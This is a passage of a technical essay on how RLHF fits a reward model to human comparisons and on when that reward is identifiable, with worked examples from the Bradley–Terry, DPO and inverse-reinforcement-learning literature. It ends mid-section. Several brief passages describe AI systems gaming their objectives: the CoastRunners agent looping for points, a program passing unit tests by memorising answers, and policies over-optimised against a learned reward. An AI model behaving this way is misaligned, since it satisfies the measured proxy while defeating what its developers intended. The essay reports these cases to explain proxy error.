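# Learning a Reward from Human Preferences: Identifiability and Approximation Error in RLHF

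## How does RLHF turn human comparisons into a reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mostly language models, on people's judgments about which of two outputs is better. Developers use it when they cannot write down what they want as a formula. They use the judgments to fit a reward model, a function that gives any output a numerical score, and then adjust the system until its outputs score well. This score, called the learned reward, r̂, stands in for a true reward, R*, which would grade every output as the developers intend but which nobody can observe.

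Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a given reward, such as the score in a video game. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, considered tasks with no such score, such as a robot scrambling an egg. If a programmer roughly defines success from the robot's sensor readings, the reward tends to favour behaviour that meets the definition without scrambling the egg properly. A person watching can tell a good attempt from a bad one, but reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone can grade. The researchers therefore asked people to compare pairs of short clips, covering less than 1% of the system's practice, and trained a neural network to predict which clip they would prefer. The network then supplied the reward for the rest of the practice. With about an hour of human feedback,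 a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

### One prompt, one response

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Following a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of situations and actions. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards counting for less. In the robot experiments, a clip lasted one or two seconds, and its score was the sum of r̂ over its steps, with every step counting equally.

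A language model is a policy too. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so each token could count as an action. But annotators usually judge the finished answer, so most work on RLHF treats the whole response y to a prompt x as a single action, after which the episode ends. The return is then a single score, r(x, y). This setup is called a contextual bandit. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that it assumes prompts are independent of one another. The prompt can include earlier turns of a conversation, but the reply is assumed to have no influence on what the user asks next.

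### The steps

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the standard procedure, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is the reference policy, π_ref, and the starting point for later training.

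For each of some 33,000 prompts, an InstructGPT contractor ranked between four and nine responses from the model. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), who had already applied the method to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, explain that they used comparisons instead of scores because people in early trials could not give consistent fine-grained scores, and comparisons were almost as useful on synthetic tasks. Comparisons are also noisy, since the InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

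Ouyang and colleagues built the reward model from a language model by replacing its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number. They trained it to give the preferred response in each pair the higher number. In a test with several such models, accuracy was 72% on the choices of contractors whose labels were in the training data and 70% on those of other contractors. Annotators agree with each other only 73% of the time, so no reward model can come near 100% accuracy in predicting their choices.

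In the last step, a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains the policy against r̂. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This step uses no new human labels. A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the reference policy, because the comparisons mostly cover the kind of text that the reference policy writes, and scores for very different text are unreliable. In the experiments of *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers preferred the summaries after a little training against the reward model, but much more training made the summaries worse, until higher scores went with lower human preference. The policy usually receives the score at the end of the response and the penalty at each token (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

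### The Bradley–Terry model

Fitting a scoring function to choices requires an annotator model, a rule for how choices depend on rewards. RLHF usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model. For two responses y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x,

P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(R*(x, y₁) − R*(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 gives 50%, and a large positive difference gives nearly 100%. Equivalently, the log-odds of the choice, log(p/(1−p)), equal the difference between the two rewards.

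Take a prompt with three possible answers, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0.

| Comparison | Difference in true reward | Probability of choosing the first |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 73% |
| A over C | 2 | 88% |
| B over C | 1 | 73% |

Someone who sees only the choices can run the calculation backwards. If annotators pick A over B 73.1% of the time, the log-odds are log(0.731/0.269), or 1.0. If they pick A over C 88.1% of the time, the log-odds are log(0.881/0.119), or 2.0. This recovers the gaps between the rewards but not their absolute level, since rewards of 12, 11 and 10 for A, B and C would produce the same percentages.

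The size of each reward gap depends entirely on how often annotators choose the option with the lower reward. If everyone always chose A over B, the log-odds would be infinite, and the data would show that A is better but not by how much. If the model holds, the comparison of A with C is redundant, because its log-odds must equal the sum of the log-odds for A over B and B over C. If annotators had chosen A over C 95% of the time (log-odds 2.9), no three rewards would fit all the choices.

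With thousands of prompts and a neural network, nobody solves for the gaps pair by pair. Training instead minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l is

−log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)),

averaged over all pairs. The quantity inside the logarithm is the probability that the Bradley–Terry model, with r̂ in place of R*, assigns to the choice the annotator actually made. Suppose r̂ puts A ahead of B by 1. A label for A then costs 0.31 and a label for B costs 1.31, and with 73.1% of labels for A the average is 0.58. A gap of 0 would cost 0.69 on average. A gap of 2 would cost 0.66, since a confident prediction pays heavily for the 27% of labels that go the other way. The average is lowest where the predicted frequency matches the observed one, at a gap of exactly 1.

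Fitting this formula is close to ordinary logistic regression and works smoothly with the usual methods for training neural networks. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) rightly introduces it as a "modeling assumption", because it is also a claim about people. It implies that a choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards, that the probability follows this particular curve, and that all annotators share the curve.

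Any increasing function F with F(t) = 1 − F(−t) can replace the logistic curve σ (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). The logistic curve corresponds to an annotator who perceives each reward with a random error from a Gumbel distribution and picks whichever response looks better. Because annotators may differ in how sharply they respond to a difference in reward, a common extension multiplies the difference by an inverse temperature β. Setting β = 2 would raise the probability of choosing A over B from 73% to 88%, while β = 0 would make every choice a coin toss. The plain formula also lets the error rate fall to zero as the difference grows, but people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the annotator answers at random 10% of the time.

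### The policy that comes out

The last training step looks for the policy π that maximises, on average over prompts,

E[r̂(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over responses from π. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average, over those same responses, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies coincide and grows as π favours responses that π_ref would seldom give. The weight λ sets the price of departing. (Many papers write β for this weight, which has nothing to do with the β of annotators.)

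The best policy for this objective has an exact form:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this expression into the objective, which for a given prompt then equals λ log Z(x) − λ KL(π ‖ π_opt). The term λ log Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and vanishes only when its two policies are the same. So the maximum lies at π_opt.

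Suppose the reference policy gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 10%, 30% and 60%, and suppose r̂ has the gaps right.

| Penalty weight λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 2 | 20% | 36% | 44% |
| 1 | 34% | 38% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 27% | 7% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

At λ = 1, the best answer is still not the most likely one, because the reference policy rarely gives it. A learned reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(1/λ), which is 2.7 at λ = 1 and about 22,000 at λ = 0.1. A mistaken gap therefore distorts the odds far more when the penalty is small.

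Actual training only approximates this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues compared the two in a test where they knew the reward function. After two million training episodes, training still fell clearly short of the optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) solves the formula for the reward, which gives λ log(π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The method puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning step but keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption about annotators.

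### Where the parts came from

Much of the mathematics is older than deep learning. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952 for experiments that compare treatments two at a time. Agresti (1992) gives the example of wine-tasters comparing several brands of chardonnay. Ernst Zermelo had already studied the same model in the 1920s for tournament results, and Elo ratings in chess use the same idea. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on which other options are available. This leads to a version of the formula for more than two options, which Ziegler and colleagues needed because their annotators picked the best of four.

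Inferring a reward from people's behaviour has a separate history. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell asked in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* which reward function would explain a given pattern of behaviour, assuming the behaviour was optimal. They found that many rewards fit the same behaviour, a problem they called degeneracy. For instance, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over demonstrations partly because people can often judge a task that they cannot perform, such as steering a robot with many joints and a body unlike their own. Others had learned rewards from comparisons before 2017, on much smaller problems.

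### Why the learned reward can differ from the true one

Degeneracy has a counterpart in RLHF. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C predict the same choices as rewards of 12, 11 and 10, so we can't tell them apart however many comparisons we collect. This ambiguity would remain even if every annotator followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Whether it matters depends on how the reward is used. For example, adding 10 to every score for a prompt does not change π_opt.

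Limited data and a limited reward model cause more familiar kinds of error. Ten annotators who compare A with B might split 7 to 3, which implies a reward gap of 0.85, or 9 to 1, which implies 2.2. About 4% of the time, all ten would choose A, and the best-fitting gap would be infinite. This estimation error shrinks as labels accumulate. A reward model that is too simple also has approximation error in the narrow sense, which more labels do not remove. For example, a model that scored answers only by length would give A and B the same score if they were equally long, however many people preferred A.

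The annotator model can also be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this problem from ambiguity. They point out that an algorithm has to assume some link between what people want and what they do, and that the real link is very complex. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model except that they answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, and the fitting procedure doesn't account for this. With unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over the three pairs, the fitted gap between A and B settles at about 0.86 instead of 1, and the gap between A and C at about 1.72 instead of 2. In this case the ranking is still correct, but the gaps are too small. More labels from the same annotators would make the estimates more precise but would not correct this error.

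## Why can the true reward not be observed?

If annotators answer at random 10% of the time, we can calculate the error in the differences between fitted rewards, provided we know the true rewards. Nobody knows them for real annotators, and researchers use "true reward" to mean at least four different things.

Liu and colleagues treat R* as a latent utility, a hidden score for each response that explains people's choices through the annotator model. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) instead targets a "deliberative reward", the evaluation a person would give after considering everything relevant. By the true reward, developers often mean the behaviour they intended, while writers on ethics tend to mean some aggregate of the interests of everyone the system affects. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes between instructions, intentions,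 revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values, and gives cases in which they conflict.

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot what to do about a child's earache, and the model produces four answers:

1. a warm, confident answer that recommends the antibiotics left over from last winter
2. an accurate answer that recommends seeing a doctor today and asking for a new prescription, which may shorten the illness a little
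3. a brief answer that gives no medical advice and refers the parent to a doctor
4. an answer that recommends painkillers and two days' wait, because most ear infections clear up by themselves and needless prescriptions breed resistant bacteria

| Meaning of "true reward" | Best answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Latent utility behind the annotator's choices | 1 | With a minute per comparison, the annotator likes the tone and misses the mistake |
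| The annotator's judgement with full information and reflection | 2 | The annotator now knows the medicine and wants the quickest recovery for the child |
| The designer's intention | 3 | The company does not want its chatbot to advise on medicines |
| An aggregate of many people's interests | 4 | One child waits a little, and antibiotics keep working for everyone else |

The annotator's comparisons are direct evidence only about the annotator's latent utility. Anyone who puts R* into the Bradley–Terry formula therefore assumes that this utility agrees with the intended standard. For the earache question, the latent utility wouldn't agree with any of the other three.

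### Behaviour mixes values with a way of deciding

Asking annotators more direct questions does not remove the difficulty. Comparisons, ratings and written critiques all depend both on what people value and on how they turn those values into an answer. An annotator who writes that answer 2 is too long may care about length, may be repeating the guidelines, or may be justifying a choice made for some other reason. Developers can write down their intentions, but Gabriel notes that a broad objective is hard to specify completely, and intentions can be misinformed.

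Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved how little behaviour settles by itself. They describe a person by a pair (p, R). R is the person's reward function, and p is a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). Even if the observer could predict perfectly what the person would do in every situation, the following would hold:

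For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because the person's planner could output the observed policy π whatever the reward function is. Ng and Russell's degeneracy arises even when the observer knows that the behaviour is optimal. Here the observer does not know how rational the person is, and watching the person in more environments may not help. For any policy an AI system adopts, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes the system's regret at least half the largest possible, where regret is the reward lost compared with the best policy.

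An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and they construct three absurd pairs that score very well:

- The person wants nothing at all (R = 0 everywhere) and just happens to follow π.
- The person always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.
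- The person always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.

Each of these needs only a few lines of code beyond a program for π. Since every explanation must contain enough information to generate π, none can be much shorter than these. A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe people's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number sways what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The claim that it is longer is a conjecture, which the two researchers support with informal arguments. The result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation takes a single symbol.

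Their other objection to simplicity does not depend on the conjecture. Negating both parts of any pair (p, R) describes a person who wants the opposite and plans to get the opposite of what they want. The new pair produces the same behaviour, and its description is longer by only two minus signs. For example, an annotator with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C who follows the Bradley–Terry model picks A over B 73% of the time. An annotator with rewards of −2, −1 and 0 who favours the worse answer to the same degree also picks A over B 73% of the time.

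The paper's appendix has a less artificial case. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one hand could beat hers, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to hold the winning hand, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he will. These two possible reward functions are opposites, and the call is consistent with both. We could learn more by watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards, but we would then rely on assumptions about how people behave with that knowledge.

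Xing derives a similar result for the comparisons in RLHF. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing response i over response j are

η + β(R*ᵢ − R*ⱼ),

where β is how much attention the annotator pays to what matters in that pair, and η is a pull towards one response for other reasons, such as its position or format. Both can vary from pair to pair. For any rewards and any values of β, suitable values of η reproduce the observed choices exactly. Take the log-odds of 1, 2 and 1 for A over B, A over C and B over C. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2, which reverse the order, fit them perfectly if β is 1 and the pulls are 2, 4 and 2.

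### What modest assumptions can restore

These results show that a reward cannot be inferred from behaviour without assumptions, but researchers are free to make them. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day and often agree. They conclude that people must share some beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these "normative assumptions" do not come from observation.

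In Xing's model, if there are no outside pulls (η = 0) and annotators never lean towards the worse response (β ≥ 0), the majority choices fix the order of A, B and C, which rules out the mirror image. They don't fix the sizes of the gaps, since rewards of 100, 1 and 0 would fit if annotators gave very little attention to whatever makes A so good. If attention is also the same for every pair, the two gaps must be equal. The Bradley–Terry model further sets β to 1, which makes each gap exactly 1.

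Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest a richer assumption, that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort. A system that assumes this can recognise when a person's plan has failed, and can give more weight to decisions the person thought about for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a similar idea and thought it extremely difficult to carry out. I consider it a promising research programme more than an answer, because somebody still has to describe people's limits correctly. Skalse (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expects that no model of behaviour will ever be free of error, which makes it important to know how much error the inference can tolerate.

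### Labels from AI models and automatic checks

Labels from an AI model are behaviour too, so they don't reveal the true reward directly either. A model can compare responses quickly and without fatigue, but its labels depend on what it learned from human text and ratings, on its own mistakes, and on its written instructions. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and developers then train it on the revisions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) warn in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that such principles and AI judges still assume that human ratings measure something stable. An AI judge may well spot the medical error in answer 1, but it cannot determine whether answer 2, 3 or 4 should win unless someone has told it which standard to apply.

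Automatic checks require no judgement at the time of scoring. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. If the goal is to prove that exact formal statement, and the checker has no bugs, then passing the check achieves the goal. But if a mathematician asked the question in ordinary language, someone first has to translate it into a formal statement, and a bad translation can make that statement trivial.

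Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the right answers, are usually further from the goal. A sorting program could pass twenty tests by storing the twenty answers. Even a program that sorts every list correctly might be slow, insecure or impossible to maintain. Gabriel mentions an agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent circled endlessly, collecting points, and never finished the race. The game computed the score correctly, but the designers had wanted the agent to finish.

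A check therefore replaces R* only where passing it is all that anyone wants. Otherwise it is another proxy for R*, often a more consistent one than a human label. Many of the things developers use RLHF to teach, such as tone, tact and what to refuse, have no such check. Ghafouri and colleagues note that preference data remain central to safety training and personalisation.

### When does a reward function exist?

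So far R* has been hidden but real. It's also possible that there is no such function to find. The classic conditions for one come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They concern preferences between lotteries, which give each outcome some probability. This suits RLHF, because a choice between two policies is a choice between two lotteries over responses. The conditions are:

- **Completeness.** For any lotteries A and B, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
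- **Transitivity.** Someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence.** Mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one the person prefers.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. This function is unique up to adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number. If A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, the person is indifferent between getting B for certain and a fair coin toss between A and C.

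This fixes the relative size of the gaps through choices about risk, whereas with the Bradley–Terry model we infer them from how often people pick the worse option. The two methods can give different results, since someone could be indifferent between B and the coin toss and still confuse A with B far more often than B with C. So a person who satisfies all four conditions may still have no utility function that fits the Bradley–Terry model.

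Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked what else is necessary if the reward is to come step by step. The reward hypothesis, due to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. Bowling and colleagues proved that a reward that depends only on the latest step exists exactly when preferences meet the four conditions and one more. After any step t, the strength of a preference between two continuations must be a fixed multiple γ(t), between 0 and 1, of its strength without that step. Utility then satisfies

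u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where h is what comes afterwards. The goal of taking different actions in two situations fails this test, because the right action in one depends on what happened in the other. The extra condition matters little when annotators score a whole response, since that score can depend on everything in it.

Reasonable goals can also violate the original four axioms. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful policy for which at most 1% of responses are harmful. Let S be a safe, dull response and H a helpful but harmful one. The developer prefers always giving S to always giving H. Now replace 99% of each policy's responses with S. The first policy still always gives S. The second gives H 1% of the time, which is within the limit and more helpful, so the developer prefers it. This reversal violates independence, so no reward function's expected value can rank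 policies as the developer does. Bowling and colleagues show that constraints on averages can also conflict with continuity.

Completeness is the condition that philosophers dispute most. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals without such incomparable options. Preference data tend to hide the problem because annotators have to pick one response even when they find the two incomparable. If their picks split evenly, the Bradley–Terry model assigns both responses the same reward.

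### Preferences that form when someone asks

Psychologists have also collected much evidence that people often form a preference while answering. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews this literature. People rate a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate, and what they seem to prefer can depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

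Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar effects in two datasets of ratings on 100-point scales. In PRISM, people rated chatbot responses. The researchers found 683 pairs of near-identical items rated by the same person, and the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, 17% of ratings on pairs with equivalent meaning differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls at 100 and a differently worded request for the same help at 0.

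The researchers then examined 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different ratings to the same exchange. They classed 25 as "non-attitudes", where the person had no preference to report, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. All 44 were selected for being inconsistent, so we can't infer from them how common non-attitudes are in general. The researchers also judged for themselves which PluriHarms prompts were equivalent, and they used only three pairs. Still, the inconsistency does not look like noise that averages out, because annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the rest did. Part of that gap could arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

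A constructed preference does not by itself rule out a reward function. If someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that one can treat this as a weak preference for A. A non-attitude is a harder case, because the fitted reward describes a preference that nobody holds. Ghafouri and colleagues think annotators probably do have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, but they worry more about judgements of harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

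### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would object to using even stable preferences as the target. A preference records which option someone ranks higher but not why, so it gives little guidance about new cases. People form preferences from values such as honesty or health, which they weigh differently in different situations. Preferences also change over time, and it isn't clear whether a system should serve the earlier or later ones. Kanwal and Tran add that AI systems help cause these changes, so a system could satisfy people's preferences partly by reshaping them. Gabriel points out that some preferences are malicious or self-destructive, and that some people have learned to want little because they never had much. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that the preferences people reveal through their choices are not enough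 for alignment.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their role, such as the ideal of a good assistant, negotiated by everyone with a stake in them. This mainly changes what R* should represent, because developers would still have to turn the standard into a training signal. If they asked annotators which response a good assistant would give, they would again have to infer a standard from choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks such as planning a trip or solving homework problems, where people are usually willing to trade one value off against another.

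The best defence of R* is that it lets us define error. Without a standard, we cannot meaningfully call a learned reward wrong, let alone separate the effects of too few labels from those of a bad annotator model. The standard also does not have to be in anyone's head. Bowling and colleagues note that people may pursue their goals irrationally and still be able to state them in a form that meets the conditions. A developer can stipulate a scoring rule for a limited task, and an experimenter can choose a reward function to serve as R* and then measure the error exactly.

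A proof that a method recovers the true reward R* applies to real annotators only to the extent that something like R* exists and their choices depend on it in the assumed way. It is harder to dismiss a proof that the method can fail even under these favourable conditions, because dropping the assumptions gives no reason to expect the method to do better.

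## What would unlimited comparisons reveal if annotators chose as assumed?

More than one reward would fit the data even if a true reward existed, annotators followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and developers had enough comparisons to know every choice probability. Whether this causes problems depends on how developers use the reward they learn.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) treat a data source as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data the source would produce under it. For comparisons, f(R) is the full list of choice probabilities under R. Reward functions with the same f(R) form a group, and no amount of data from that source can tell them apart. A method that fits the data perfectly learns some member of the group that contains the true reward R*, and which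 member it learns depends on details of the method, such as a tendency towards smooth functions. The true reward is identifiable if its group has no other member, and partially identifiable otherwise.

Now let g be whatever the developers compute from the reward, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless for that purpose if, for all pairs of rewards,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

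Every reward in a group then leads to the same result. The framework also implies that no processing of the data can recover a distinction the data source has lost. Limited data and wrong annotator models cause further errors, which later sections cover.

### One prompt and many prompts

Take the answers A, B and C from before, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and suppose that another reward r predicts the same choice probabilities. The logistic function σ is strictly increasing, so equal probabilities require equal differences:

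r(A) − r(B) = R*(A) − R*(B).

Rearranging gives r(A) − R*(A) = r(B) − R*(B), so r exceeds R* by the same amount, c, at A and B. The same argument covers C. Therefore r = R* + c, where c can be any constant because it cancels when annotators compare two answers.

This derivation assumes that β, the sharpness of annotators' choices, is 1. If β is unknown, the choices determine only the products β(R*(y₁) − R*(y₂)). For example, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 with β = 1 predict the same choices as rewards of 4, 2 and 0 with β = 0.5. The data therefore determine R* only up to a positive scale factor and an added constant, so the learned reward is r = aR* + c with a > 0. Most reward models assume β = 1, so with unlimited data they learn R* multiplied by the true β, plus a constant.

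Developers usually handle the constant by convention. Liu and colleagues mention imposing a normalisation or using the learned reward only for the comparisons and rankings it implies. Rafailov and colleagues describe earlier work that shifts the scores to average zero for each prompt.

Annotators normally compare answers to the same prompt, so any function of the form R*(x, y) + c(x), where the constant c(x) can differ between prompts, fits the comparisons as well as R* does. A reward model could score a superb poem at 3 and a mediocre computer program at 8, and the comparisons would not be evidence that the program was better.

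The comparisons can be drawn as a graph in which each response is a dot and a line joins any two responses that annotators compare. If a path connects two responses, the data determine the gap between their rewards, because the gaps along the path add up. If no path connects them, that gap is arbitrary, so the rewards in each separate cluster can all be shifted by a constant of their own. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dataset that compares poems with poems and code with code but never poems with code. Asking annotators to choose between one poem and one program often enough would join those two clusters and remove one of the constants.

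### Do scores for different prompts mean anything in practice?

A real reward model is a single neural network, and its constants aren't set separately for each prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested whether the resulting scores are informative when compared across prompts. It used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated four responses to each prompt for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six open reward models scored all the responses, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring 30%, regardless of prompt. This resembles how developers filter training data.

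Random selection would give an average rating of 2.83. The reward models' selections averaged between 3.20 and 3.33. The researchers then had other language models write reference responses to each prompt, and subtracted the references' average score from the scores of the original four responses. This changes only c(x), so the ranking within each prompt stays the same. The average rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points across all six models, and by 0.15 to 0.33 for the three that had learned from pairwise preferences.

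So those three models had learned something useful about which prompts had good answers, although their training loss is the same for every c(x). This information presumably came from the way the networks generalise. It helps anyone who filters data with a reward model, but it isn't guaranteed, since another network could fit the same comparisons just as well and have useless constants.

### Potential shaping

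With trajectories, rewards can differ in a less obvious way. Potential shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. A reward's weight is multiplied by γ for each step of delay, so later rewards count for less. States that end the episode have a potential of 0.

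Suppose a courier robot can deliver a parcel directly, for a reward of 6. It can also stop at a depot first, for a reward of 0, and then deliver two parcels, for a reward of 10. Let γ be 0.9 and the depot's potential be 10.

| | Original reward | Shaped, Φ(start) = 0 | Shaped, Φ(start) = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to depot | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| Depot to finish | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Start to finish | 6 | 6 | 2 |
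| Return via the depot | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Return of direct delivery | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The first shaping moves the reward from the delivery to the arrival at the depot and leaves both returns unchanged. The second also lowers both returns by 4. The depot route's return is 3 higher in every column. The potentials of intermediate states cancel in the sum of discounted rewards, so a complete trajectory from s₀ has a return of G − Φ(s₀), where G is its original return. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

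The constant c(x) from the previous section is a special case. If the prompt is the starting state and the response ends the episode, setting Φ(x) = −c(x) adds c(x) to the reward of every response.

### What each kind of comparison leaves open

Skalse and colleagues worked out what ambiguity about the reward remains for several kinds of data. They distinguish whole trajectories, which begin in a starting state and go on forever, from fragments, which can begin anywhere and have any finite length. After an episode ends, the reward is 0 at every step. "Noisy" annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with a known β, applied to returns instead of single scores. "Noiseless" annotators always pick the option with the higher return. A transition, meaning one step (s, a, s′), is impossible if the environment never produces it, and unreachable if no trajectory from a starting state can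 contain it.

| Data | What the data leave open |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments (Theorem 3.8) | Rewards of impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories (Theorem 3.9) | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments (Theorem 3.10) | At least a positive scale factor and rewards of impossible transitions; in some environments, also any change that preserves the order of single-step rewards and keeps zero at zero |
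| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories (Theorem 3.11) | At least everything that noisy comparisons of whole trajectories leave open, and a positive scale factor |
| Noiseless choices between lotteries over whole trajectories (Theorem 3.12) | Everything that noisy comparisons of whole trajectories leave open, and a positive scale factor |

The first result is surprisingly strong, since it doesn't leave even a constant undetermined. The proof uses comparisons between a single step and an empty fragment, whose return is 0. The log-odds of preferring the step are then β times its reward, so dividing by β gives the reward itself. For the courier robot, under the original reward, annotators would be indifferent between the trip to the depot and the empty fragment, but under the first shaping they would nearly always choose the trip.

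Nobody collects data like this. In the robot experiments of Christiano and colleagues, annotators compared clips of about the same length. If all clips have the same number of steps, adding a constant to the reward of every step adds the same amount to every clip's total, so comparisons can't reveal the constant. But the constant can change which behaviour has the higher total reward. Suppose the true reward is −1 per step, and a robot can finish a job in 2 steps or in 10. The fast way has the higher total, −2 against −10. A learned reward that is higher by 2 at every step fits all the comparisons of equal-length clips, but it gives the slow way the higher total, 10 against 2. Skalse and colleagues leave limits on the length of fragments to future work.

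Theorem 3.9 is closer to RLHF for language models, where annotators see finished answers. It is still somewhat optimistic because it assumes that annotators also compare trajectories from different starting states, which forces the potential to be the same at all of them. If every prompt is a separate starting state and annotators never compare across prompts, each prompt can have its own potential, which brings back c(x). Exact numerical scores for whole trajectories would add little to noisy comparisons, since they would only require the potential at the starting states to be zero.

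### Why noisy choices reveal more

Annotators who make mistakes reveal more about the reward than annotators who don't. Compare two possible sets of rewards for A, B and C:

| | Rewards 10, 9, 0 | Rewards 10, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
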